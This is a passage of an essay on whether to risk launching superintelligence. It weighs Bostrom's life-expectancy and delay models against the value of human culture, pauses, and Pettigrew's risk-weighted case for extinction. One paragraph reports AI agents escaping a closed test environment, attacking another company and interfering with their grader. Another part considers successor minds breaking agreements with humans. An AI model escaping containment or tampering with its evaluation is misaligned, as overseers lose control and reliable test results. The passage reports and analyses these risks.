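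The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks that Bostrom has replaced people's preferences with their wellbeing. He guesses that an average person would not accept a 95 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000, or a 20 per cent risk, or even 1 per cent. He calls it paternalism to override that preference on the grounds that people are confused about what they want, when everyone might die as a result. His guess is plausible, but he has no survey to support it, and many people might answer differently after a cancer diagnosis. He also worries that readers will take Bostrom's paper as advice, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one perspective.

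### The lottery for three per cent

Bostrom's model has another awkward consequence. He defines the risk as the chance that AI kills everyone, but says in a footnote that it could also be the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter therefore imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the model favours a deal that most people would think monstrous.

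Yet the commenter argued that the original gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it has a 97 per cent chance of leaving nobody. Three per cent of humanity is about 240 million people, who could have children and rebuild. If a lottery chose whole families and groups of friends, the survivors might keep many of their languages and customs too.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He said the model leaves out, among other things, how benefits are distributed. He added that a random lottery would give people equal chances but very unequal results, and that killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes were equally good. The commenter accepted the correction about the 97 per cent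 figure, but pointed out that under Bostrom's more detailed models, launching can still be the best choice at a risk of about 32 per cent.

### Adding culture to the calculation

The following extension of the model is not Bostrom's, and its numbers are invented for illustration. Let C be the value of human culture continuing, measured in years of life per living person. If C is 400 and there are eight billion people, the continuation of culture is worth 3.2 trillion years of life. C might represent culture's final value, or how strongly living people want it to continue. C should not include the pleasure they get from culture, which counts toward their quality of life.

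If nobody launches superintelligence, each person gets 40 years and culture continues, so the total is 40 + C. A launch that succeeds and preserves culture gives 1,400 + C, and a launch that fails gives 0. Launching is then better when (1 − x) × (1,400 + C) is greater than 40 + C, which means that

x < 1 − (40 + C)/(1,400 + C)

If a successful launch ends human culture, perhaps because people leave everything to machines, it gives only 1,400, and the limit becomes 1 − (40 + C)/1,400.

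Culture might also be lost without superintelligence, for example through nuclear war or slow assimilation. Suppose the chance of that is 50 per cent, people still get their 40 years on average, and a successful launch would make culture safe. Never launching is then worth 40 + 0.5C, and the limit is 1 − (40 + 0.5C)/(1,400 + C).

| C, in years per person | Highest acceptable risk if success preserves culture | If success ends culture | If success preserves culture that otherwise has a 50% chance of being lost |
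|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| 40 | 94.4% | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| 400 | 75.6% | 68.6% | 86.7% |
| 1,360 | 49.3% | 0% | 73.9% |
| 10,000 | 11.9% | no risk acceptable | 55.8% |

A modest value for culture makes little difference. If C is 40, the survival of culture is worth as much as all the remaining years of everyone now alive, but the limit falls by less than three percentage points. C has to be in the hundreds or thousands to change most decisions, and it is hard to know whether C is that large. Many people would probably agree that everyone should give up a year of life so that human culture could outlive them. Nobody has ever had 400 extra years of life, so it is much harder to say whether everyone should give those up.

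The acceptable risk also depends heavily on whether a successful launch would preserve culture. When C reaches 1,360, a launch that was certain to succeed but would end human culture is no better than never launching. If the same launch preserved culture, a risk of up to 49.3 per cent would be acceptable in the model. Two people who agree about the value of culture and the danger of the technology could therefore still disagree about the launch. One might expect superintelligence to help preserve culture, for example by translating every Welsh poem, while the other expects that nobody would be left who wants to read the poems.

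Valuing culture highly does not always favour caution. If C is 10,000, a 50 per cent chance of losing culture without a launch raises the limit on acceptable risk from 11.9 to 55.8 per cent. This limit never falls below 50 per cent, however large C is, because a launch with a 49 per cent risk gives culture a better chance than doing nothing. But if a successful launch also had a 50 per cent chance of ending culture, the limit would be only about 21 per cent. So someone who cares deeply about culture needs good estimates of how likely it is to survive with and without a launch.

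For someone who counts future people, their welfare may matter much more than C, the extra value placed on culture. If humanity stays at its present size for another million years, each year adds one year of life per person now alive. If success preserves that future without improving it, the limit on acceptable risk is already only 0.136 per cent before counting culture. Adding 10,000 for culture lowers it to 0.134 per cent. If success would instead double the value of the million years, the limit would be about 50 per cent, because a much better future can also count in favour of the gamble. The extra value of culture makes the biggest difference for someone who counts only the welfare of living people but thinks their culture should outlast them.

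### Adding up, when the prize has no clear limit

In a replacement choice, the better future might contain far more than 1,400 years for each living person. In the invented figures used earlier for Shiller's argument, a human generation has a total welfare of 500 billion units and an artificial generation has 9,000 billion, a difference of 8,500 billion. If the survival of human culture is worth a fixed 100,000 billion units, the artificial population's extra welfare makes up for the loss of that culture by the twelfth generation.

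If we instead counted culture's value once per generation, it would need to be worth more than 8,500 billion each time, or 17 times the welfare of everyone alive. If the artificial population spread to a thousand planets, culture would have to be worth about 18,000 times that welfare. Simply adding the values together treats culture and welfare alike and lets either outweigh the other. But once we give culture a fixed value, the welfare of a large enough population of happy machines will always exceed it.

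Giving culture an enormous value creates other problems. If culture is worth 17 times the welfare of a generation, raising its chance of survival by about six percentage points would justify sacrificing all of that welfare. Few people who love their culture would want their children to live worthless lives for that. Fanciullo's objection that any exact weight is arbitrary also applies, and is more serious when the weight has to be so large.

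Baum and Owe test how much weight diversity deserves by imagining a genie that will rearrange all the matter in the cosmos into whatever pattern is morally best. The genie has to obey the laws of physics but makes no mistakes. If only wellbeing matters, and one arrangement of atoms produces more of it than any other, the genie might repeat that arrangement everywhere. The cosmos would then contain as much wellbeing as possible but very little diversity.

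They disagree about what to ask for. One would tell the genie to maximise the other values and use diversity only to break ties. The other would give diversity some weight and accept slightly less wellbeing for it, but not much less. Suppose the tiled cosmos has a wellbeing of 100 and a varied one has 98. The first would choose the tiled cosmos, while the second would choose the varied one if its diversity is worth more than 2 units of wellbeing. If the varied cosmos had a wellbeing of only 80, the second might still choose the tiled one.

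Both authors report their intuitions about a case that nobody can picture very well, and they expect others to disagree. Their intuitions still count for something because they argue at length that diversity is good for its own sake. Their example also concerns only which arrangement would be best, not what we may destroy to reach it. A person could tell the genie that a universe of varied and happy machines would be best, and still refuse to let it destroy an existing city to make one.

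### When more of the same adds less

A defender of culture might argue that the value of the better future has a limit, however large its population grows. In the capsule example, Baum and Owe thought a second cup would add less than the first, and Hurka suggested something similar about people. Suppose the first billion successor minds of one kind are worth 1,000 units, and each further billion adds 1 per cent less than the billion before. Their total value can never exceed 100,000 units. If human culture is worth 150,000, no number of these minds could make up for its loss.

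This avoids an absurdly large value for culture, and it explains why a galaxy of identical happy minds seems disappointing. But successors that differed from one another could exceed the limit. Two very different kinds of mind could be worth up to 200,000, which is more than human culture. So diminishing returns help a lot to keep human culture from being outweighed by endless copies of one mind, but much less to keep it from being outweighed by a varied civilisation of machines. They can also count against continuing human history, if another century would be much like the ones before.

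Suffering creates a further problem if the value of happy minds levels off as their number grows. Each billion minds might include a few in agony, whose suffering subtracts 10 units. If we count that suffering in full, the whole future becomes worse than nothing after about 10,000 billion minds, even though nearly all of them are happy. We could avoid this by letting the importance of suffering level off too, but then it would hardly matter whether the latest victims were in agony, which is a worse result. Diminishing returns are more plausible for the value of variety or great works than for what happens to each person.

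### Putting culture first

Someone who doubts that any amount of happiness could make up for the end of human culture may want to put culture before everything else. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow. Similarly, we would first compare two futures by whether human culture survives, and consider welfare only if they were equal on that.

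On this view, even an infinite number of happy machines could not outweigh culture. But we are never certain whether culture will survive, so we have to compare its chances under each choice. Suppose a new vaccine would save a million lives a year, but the laboratory that makes it has a one in a trillion chance of releasing something that kills everyone. If nothing else affected culture's chances, we would have to let the million people die every year. And if a slightly better telescope for spotting asteroids improved culture's chances by one in a trillion, while feeding the hungry did not improve them, we would have to buy the telescope before feeding anyone.

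Giving culture's survival lexical priority may not forbid the gamble on superintelligence, and could require it. If culture has a 50 per cent chance of surviving without superintelligence and a 51 per cent chance with it, we would have to launch it, despite a 49 per cent chance of killing everyone. People who find lexical priority attractive usually want to rule out reckless gambles, so this result would dismay them.

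We could ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. This would allow the vaccine. But then a chance just above the threshold would outweigh any number of lives, even though we would ignore one that was only slightly smaller. Small risks also add up. If people took a million independent steps, each with a risk just under one in a million, the chance that at least one ended human culture would be about 63 per cent.

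The Baum and Owe author who uses diversity as a tiebreaker has the opposite priority and puts welfare first. Uncertainty is a problem for this view too, because two real policies will almost never have exactly the same expected welfare. The tiebreaker would almost never apply, and a tiny expected gain in happiness would be enough to justify losing every human culture. In practice, this is very hard to distinguish from giving diversity no weight at all.

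### A limit on what people may do

We can also protect culture without deciding how much it is worth. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. They think this because there are things we may not do to people, even to bring about a better result, and not because they value his life above the other five. Similarly, we might say that nobody may end human culture to replace it with something better, no matter how many happy machines the replacement would contain.

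This constraint avoids some of the strange demands of lexical priority. It forbids people from destroying human culture but does not require them to spend every penny on protecting it. The million people could have their vaccine if its risk was small enough, much as we let people drive even though they might hit a pedestrian.

The lottery for 3 per cent of humanity shows why we may need a constraint as well as a value for culture. If the survivors keep human culture going, the lottery is worth 42 + C and doing nothing is worth 40 + C, where C is the value of culture. The lottery is worth more whatever C is, so raising the value of culture cannot explain what is wrong with the lottery. The obvious explanation is that we may not kill 97 per cent of people to give the others longer lives.

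Bostrom allowed for this kind of explanation when he suggested that running such a lottery might be worse than letting technology progress. But building superintelligence is also an act, and a company that launched it with a known 30 per cent chance of killing everyone would be doing more than letting technology progress. Haggstrom wants a different kind of constraint, which would forbid the launch unless a solid majority of the world's people had agreed to it.

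One objection to a constraint is that it may forbid us to end one culture even if this is the only way to stop someone else from ending five. Many people who believe in constraints allow exceptions when keeping to them would be disastrous, so they have to say how bad a disaster must be to justify one. Drawing that line is easier in a replacement choice, because if we decline to create a trillion happy machines, the machines never exist and nobody suffers a disaster. It is harder if living people would die during a delay when superintelligence might have saved them.

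A constraint against ending culture also does little to prevent endings that nobody chooses. Kulveit and colleagues feared that people might gradually lose their part in culture as machines took over more of the work. Each company that used a machine to write its songs would be doing something harmless on its own, so it would be hard to say which had violated the constraint. To prevent that outcome, people would have to value human culture enough to pay for it, for instance by hiring a human songwriter when a machine was cheaper.

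Shiller's readers would most clearly violate the constraint if they set out to end human life so that better creatures could have the Earth. A scientist who builds superintelligence to cure cancer has no such aim, but she may impose a serious risk of the same result. We would not stop her over a chance of one in a trillion, and most of us would stop her at one in three. The constraint does not specify a threshold between those figures, so we would still have to consider how much good she could do, how much would be lost if she failed, and whether she could do the same good more safely.

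## Can the gamble be delayed or limited so that both are kept?

The scientist who wants to cure cancer may be able to make her machine safer by waiting. Humans and successor minds may also be able to share the universe, so nobody would have to give up the Earth for the better future. If either plan worked, people could keep human culture and still get most of what the gamble offers.

### What waiting is worth

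Economists first studied this problem in decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, considered irreversible decisions, such as clearing a forest, made before anyone knows how valuable the land would be if left alone. Someone who leaves the forest standing can still clear it later, so waiting has an extra value. Economists call this quasi-option value, and most other people call it option value.

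Suppose a company can build a machine whose design has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. A sound machine would bring benefits worth 100, and a faulty one would do damage worth 200. Building it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. The company could instead spend a few years finding out whether the design is sound, and build the machine only if it is. By then the benefits would be worth only 90, because some of the people it could have helped would have died. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is 32 more than building now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on environmental decisions, would call that 32 the option value, meaning the difference in expected value between waiting and the best choice the company could commit to today.

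Now suppose a faulty machine would also end every human culture, a further loss of 100. Building it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Waiting is still worth 72, because a company that discovers the fault will not build the machine. The option value rises from 32 to 52, and the largest reduction in benefits that the company should accept in order to wait rises from 50 to 75.

The same would be true if the machine threatened a species. Both losses count for so much because nobody could undo them. If engineers could switch off a faulty machine and repair all the damage for 20, building it at once would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, and the company should not wait.

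For waiting to help, people also have to learn something from it. A company that learned nothing and then built the machine anyway would get 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200 = 32, which is worse than building it today. People could learn about something other than safety, such as whether machines can be conscious, which would matter a great deal in a replacement choice.

But option value does not support a permanent ban. In the example, never building the machine is worth 0 and waiting is worth 72. The OECD similarly argues that waiting is better than promising to preserve a forest forever if new information could show that clearing it would be better. Someone who objects to successor minds even if everything goes to plan therefore needs a different argument.

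Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where a government that waits for better science can avoid wasting money but cannot undo the warming that happens in the meantime. Similarly, people who die while researchers make superintelligence safer cannot be brought back, just as a lost language cannot.

There is little evidence about how large option value usually is. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that how much the forests were worth mattered considerably more. The same is probably true of culture, so two people who disagree about whether culture is worth 100 or 10,000 would not resolve much of their disagreement by agreeing about option value.

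### Ten million years or eight months

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers delay from an impersonal view. He imagines our descendants settling the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion biological humans could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would waste only a tiny part of the time available, while extinction would lose all the lives that could have been lived in it. One per cent of even one billion years is 10 million years, and Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

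Bostrom adds that his conclusion would hold even if diversity were part of what makes the future good and grew more slowly as the population increased, as long as some other important part, such as welfare, kept adding up. On this view, human culture makes little difference to the timing, because the number of future lives already justifies great caution.

A percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of at most ten million years, but it does not follow that anyone should wait that long, because other dangers continue during a delay. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that something else kills everyone, and that superintelligence would remove this danger. Suppose also that launching superintelligence today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that research reduces this risk by a tenth each year. Humanity would then have the best chance of surviving if it waited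 about 29 years. By that time the risk from superintelligence would be just under 1 per cent, and each further year of waiting would add more danger than it removed.

With the same 20 per cent risk and the same rate of progress, the first timing model in Bostrom's 2026 paper gives a delay of about eight months. The difference comes from whose lives he counts. The 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, and if people have 40 years left on average, about one in 40 of them dies each year. His formula for the best delay, in years, is:

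t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it (about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year). The annual death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400, the same lifespans as in his go/no-go model. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

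| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | none | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 19.7 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the best delays in the model are short. When research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when research is very fast, it is soon finished. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. A short delay can still leave a lot of risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in the model is as soon as the risk is down to about 19 per cent.

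The best length of delay depends heavily on the death rate. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years when people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence. It would be about 24 years if they could expect 200 more years, and about four if they could expect only 20. A cure for ageing that did not need superintelligence would therefore make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if people knew age-related decline was about to slow by 90 per cent, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He doubts that weaker AI systems will reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach the whole world.

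Discounting the future can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the year before, the best delay in the same example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the centuries they hope to gain count for less. But if life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, the same discount rate cuts the best delay from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because people are less willing to wait for the better life. However good that life would be, the best delay in this example never falls below about three and a half years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

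Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Safety researchers can only study weaker predecessors until someone builds a system capable of superintelligence. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, slower progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. In most versions of this model, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years once the system is built. It can even be worth hurrying to build it, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

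His last model includes option value, because it replaces a fixed launch date with a rule for responding to tests. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced its danger by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing one fails 80 per cent of its tests. People launch early if the tests keep going well and wait longer if they do not. The expected delay is usually no more than a year or two, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with.

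These results depend on people being able to study a dangerous system safely. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked another company and tried to interfere with the system grading them. A superintelligence would presumably be better at escaping and interfering with its tests. If so, the period between its creation and its release could be the most dangerous, and its test results might be less useful than Bostrom assumes.

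Like the go/no-go model, the timing models leave out any value culture has beyond the lives of people now living. We can add this value using C from the earlier extension of that model, which is the value of human culture continuing, measured in years of life per living person. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and a successful launch would make culture safe. If C is 400, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 12. If C is 10,000, it rises to about 35 years, when the risk is a little over 1 per cent. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of losing culture in some other way, the best delay with C at 10,000 falls to between 15 and 16 years. A person who cares a great deal about culture should therefore be willing to wait decades, rather than the years Bostrom would wait, but not indefinitely.

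### How a pause can go wrong

Nobody can simply choose a launch date for the whole world, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that trying could backfire. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful companies, less cooperative countries or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. Enforcement might require a powerful global authority, which could become totalitarian, and a temporary pause might turn into a permanent ban.

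A totalitarian authority could do more damage to the variety of human life than a few more years of ordinary AI progress. The risk of a permanent ban is harder to judge. Bostrom compares it to the case of someone who means to go swimming but puts it off each time she reaches the cold water. He thinks a permanent ban would waste the immense promise of superintelligence. A value conservative who never wanted superintelligence might be fairly content with a ban, though she would have to accept that people would go on dying of old age.

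Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, and some may be less likely than they sound. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the fear that Chinese developers would take the lead if American ones slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American advances. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too. Limits on American companies' computing power would still reduce their lead.

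He thinks the least harmful kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra care. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he estimates the lead at only a few months.

### What AI developers proposed in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes their worry that once AI systems do much of the research, they may improve faster than people can understand or control them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the broader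 reason that society may need time to "harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay in September. According to Holland & Knight, his two main reasons were that AI is speeding up its own development and that the escape in July showed existing safeguards were inadequate. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having democratic countries agree on safety standards, and eventually reaching a global agreement. Holland & Knight warn that competing companies may break American antitrust law if they agree to slow down.

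On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check that the delay is real. Six weeks is shorter than any of the delays in the table above, although Anthropic was not about to launch superintelligence and could delay again.

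OpenAI published a proposal the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company wants to limit how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

The reasons given for these proposals are safety and human control, not the variety of human cultures. This affects how long a delay would last, because Anthropic would resume training once it was satisfied with its security and the model's alignment, even if success would leave human culture with no future. OpenAI's proposal comes closer to protecting culture because it addresses the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues feared. But humans could still be firmly in control of a world in which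 everyone shared one language and one way of life.

### One star among 100 billion

Even after the longest delay, people would have to decide, but they might avoid choosing between humans and successor minds by sharing the galaxy. It has roughly 100 billion stars. If humans kept the Sun and successor minds took all the others, the successors would give up about one part in 100 billion, the equivalent of one dollar from a $100 billion fortune. If humans kept a thousand stars, the successors would still give up only about one part in 100 million.

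The successors might not have to give up the whole Sun either. Only about one two-billionth of its light falls on the Earth, so they could collect nearly all the rest without depriving anyone on Earth of sunlight.

Someone who simply adds up welfare may still refuse this bargain, even though it looks excellent. In the figures used earlier for Shiller's argument, an artificial generation living on Earth has 8,500 billion more units of welfare than a human one. That difference is the same whether the successors have one planet or a whole galaxy. Leaving the Earth to humans gives up a small share of the total, but someone who adds up welfare cares about the amount. The bargain is much more attractive to anyone who thinks that another planet full of similar minds would add less than the first did.

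She might still agree if sharing made success more likely. Suppose humans who expected to keep the Earth would resist less, and this raised the chance of settling the galaxy by one in ten billion. That increase would be worth ten stars on average, while sharing would mean giving up only one.

Humans living only on Earth would be too small a share of the galaxy's population to raise its diversity much on Stirling's measure, just as a token number of humans would hardly raise diversity on Earth. The better reason to leave humans the Earth is that humanity itself, or its cultures, are worth keeping as the particular things they are.

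Leaving Earth alone would also be the greatest sacrifice at the beginning. When successor minds first appear, nearly all the mines, factories and power stations they can use will be on Earth. They would have to spare the planet before expansion into space had made it a small share of their resources, and that expansion would be slow. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, and light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

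### Whether humans could rely on the arrangement

Once successors were far more powerful than humans, nobody could make them keep the agreement. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux, when few settlers wanted the land. Prospectors found gold there, and in 1877 the government took it back. An agreement with successor minds would have to last much longer. If they had a 1 per cent chance of breaking it each century, the chance that humans still had the Earth after 10,000 years would be about 37 per cent.

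On the other hand, if successors could spare humans with so little sacrifice, even a weak desire to do so would be enough. Bostrom says it is far from certain that everyone would die even if people launched a superintelligence with the wrong goals. But the ease of sparing humans would not protect them much from carelessness. Sailors could easily have spared the dodo, and probably few of them wanted to wipe it out, but they hunted it and brought rats and pigs to its island, and it was extinct within a century.

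Designers could try to give successor minds a lasting concern for human cultures. To rely on this, they would have to get a very capable mind to want what they intended, which is the same problem that makes superintelligence dangerous. Humans could instead keep enough power to enforce the agreement. The successors would then have to stay fairly weak, as OpenAI's limits might ensure, and people would lose some of the benefits they hoped for.

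Even if the successors kept their word, humans would still depend on them. Dependent communities can have lively cultures. The Amish, for example, have kept their language and religion inside a much larger society, and they decide together which machines to accept. They rely on courts run by outsiders, and in 1972 the American Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But the Amish can understand the law, vote and argue their case, while humans might be unable to follow the reasoning of the minds that governed them, let alone change it.

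Successors would also have good reason to restrict what humans could invent. A human society free to build its own superintelligence might create a rival or threaten the arrangement, so the successors would probably forbid humans from building one. Humans could still write songs, change their marriage customs and start new religions, but they could no longer decide what humanity would eventually become. The decision to launch successor minds would have taken that choice from every later generation.

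Even kind guardians might discourage changes that made human cultures less recognisable, if they loved those cultures as they were in the twenty-first century. On Patten's account of culture, each generation inherits a way of life and may alter it. This suggests that real protection would have to let people change in ways their guardians disliked. It would also have to let them leave, and if most young people left to join the successors, the Earth could slowly empty without anyone breaking the agreement.

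Before the launch, while people could still refuse to go ahead, they would have to agree on what humans may build, who settles disputes and whether those who leave may come back. A pause long enough to make a machine safe might be far too short for them to reach that agreement.

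## Who is entitled to take the risk for everyone?

An agreement with successor minds would bind people who want very different futures. A Californian engineer may hope to live for a thousand years and explore the galaxy. An Amish farmer may hope to die at eighty among his grandchildren and go to heaven. He may also think a world run by machines would be a disaster, even if it made everyone healthy. More research on AI safety would not settle their disagreement, which is about what a good outcome would be.

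People who disagree about what would make the future better usually cope by living apart or by changing course later. An engineer can stay in San Francisco and a farmer in Ohio, and voters who dislike a new law can elect a government to repeal it. Neither works for a step that affects the whole world and that nobody can undo. Whoever takes it chooses one idea of a better future for everyone else.

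Cultural diversity therefore raises a question about authority as well as value. A surgeon may be right that an operation would help her patient, but she is not entitled to operate if he refuses. Likewise, being right about which future is best does not by itself entitle the engineer to impose it on the farmer. The farmer can object because his own future is at stake, without claiming that the Amish way of life has final value or that variety is good in itself.

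### One idea of a good future

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that research on existential risk relies too heavily on one idea of a good future, which it calls the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines the transhumanist belief that enhanced or artificial beings could have much better lives than ours, the total utilitarian belief that we should create as much wellbeing as possible, and the strong longtermist belief that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now.

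These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's influential classification of existential catastrophes includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that humanity could then suffer an existential catastrophe by living sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, which the farmer might call a triumph. They go too far when they suggest that this makes such a future morally equivalent to a nuclear war that kills everyone, since one category can contain both bad outcomes and much worse ones. Still, a researcher who uses the classification has already sided with the engineer on whether such a future is a catastrophe.

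Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share this outlook is suggestive but limited. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, and only some of these are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey covered the general public, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas. They also accept that an unrepresentative view may be true, but they worry that a small group, with money from billionaires and growing influence on governments, will decide which risks everyone else should run.

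Researchers can reply that preventing extinction helps almost everyone, whatever future they want. Even someone who only wants to keep Welsh alive needs there to be people in 2100. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give us reasons to prevent extinction, such as duties to other generations, though they doubt that those theories support strong longtermism. They would like researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of what would be lost, so that people with different ideals could use the results.

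The reply explains how people who would never agree on a utopia can work together to stop an engineered pandemic. But it does not justify gambling with human survival for a prize that not everyone wants. Supporters of the gamble may answer that superintelligence would also protect humanity from other dangers. The farmer could accept that reason if it is true, but he could not be expected to accept a greater risk of extinction just so that other people can explore the galaxy.

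### Deferring to the more cautious

Even people who share a goal may disagree about how much to risk for it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader falls, she will pull the others down and they will be badly hurt. All eight care equally about reaching the summit and avoiding injury, and they agree about the odds, but five would go on and three would turn back. The leader knows this but has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, although most of the group would go on.

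He relies on a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which rational people can differ in how much weight they give to the worst outcomes. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, the theory gives:

value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

Here p is the chance of the best outcome and r(p) is the weight a person gives to that chance. She is risk neutral if r(p) = p and cautious if r(p) = p². In one of Pettigrew's examples, a birdwatcher chooses between two nature reserves. At the first she will certainly see 49 new species, and at the second she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. A risk-neutral birdwatcher values the second reserve at 50 and chooses it. A cautious birdwatcher with r(p) = p² values it at 0.25 × 100 = 25 and chooses the first.

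Buchak thinks that when we choose for someone without knowing their attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strong, because even a one-in-a-million chance that the person would refuse the risk could then determine the choice. He would instead give extra weight to more cautious attitudes, and only when somebody might be harmed. On his view, a government could build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think they are too dangerous.

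How much this principle restrains a launch depends on what else people value. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, a risk-neutral person who counts only years of life accepts a risk of up to 97 per cent. A more cautious person, with r(p) = p², accepts up to about 83 per cent if she treats her 40 remaining years as certain. If both also value the survival of human culture at 1,360 years of life per person, and expect a successful launch to preserve it, the limit is about 49 per cent for the risk-neutral person and 29 per cent for the cautious one.

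### From caution to extinction

Pettigrew concludes, much more alarmingly, that deferring to the cautious may require us to hasten human extinction. He compares a billion-year future in which nearly everyone lives in bliss with one in which nearly everyone lives in agony. He assumes that the agony is as bad as the bliss is good, and gives the happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million. Most of the remaining probability goes to something mediocre. Since the happy future is 100 times as likely, a risk-neutral person should try to make humanity last.

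The result changes with r(p) = p^1.5, which is less cautious than p². The happy future then has a weight of 0.00001^1.5, or about 0.00000003, and the miserable future has a weight of 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1.5, or about 0.00000015. The miserable future counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one, although it is 100 times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both long futures more likely, so a cautious person should prefer a peaceful end to humanity. Most people are somewhat cautious, so Pettigrew argues that someone who is not may have to make this choice for them.

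Pettigrew does not recommend that anyone act on this. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with longtermists' account of what is good, or with judging acts by their consequences, but he takes no side.

The conclusion also depends on how much culture is worth. Great art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With r(p) = p^1.5, Pettigrew finds that hastening extinction is still better if these goods multiply the value of the happy future by 2.5, but not if they multiply it by much more. For someone slightly more cautious, hastening extinction is still better even if they multiply it by eight. The miserable future would also be less bad if humanity's existence were valuable in any condition, but Pettigrew doubts that it is, because the people in that future never do the things that make human beings valuable.

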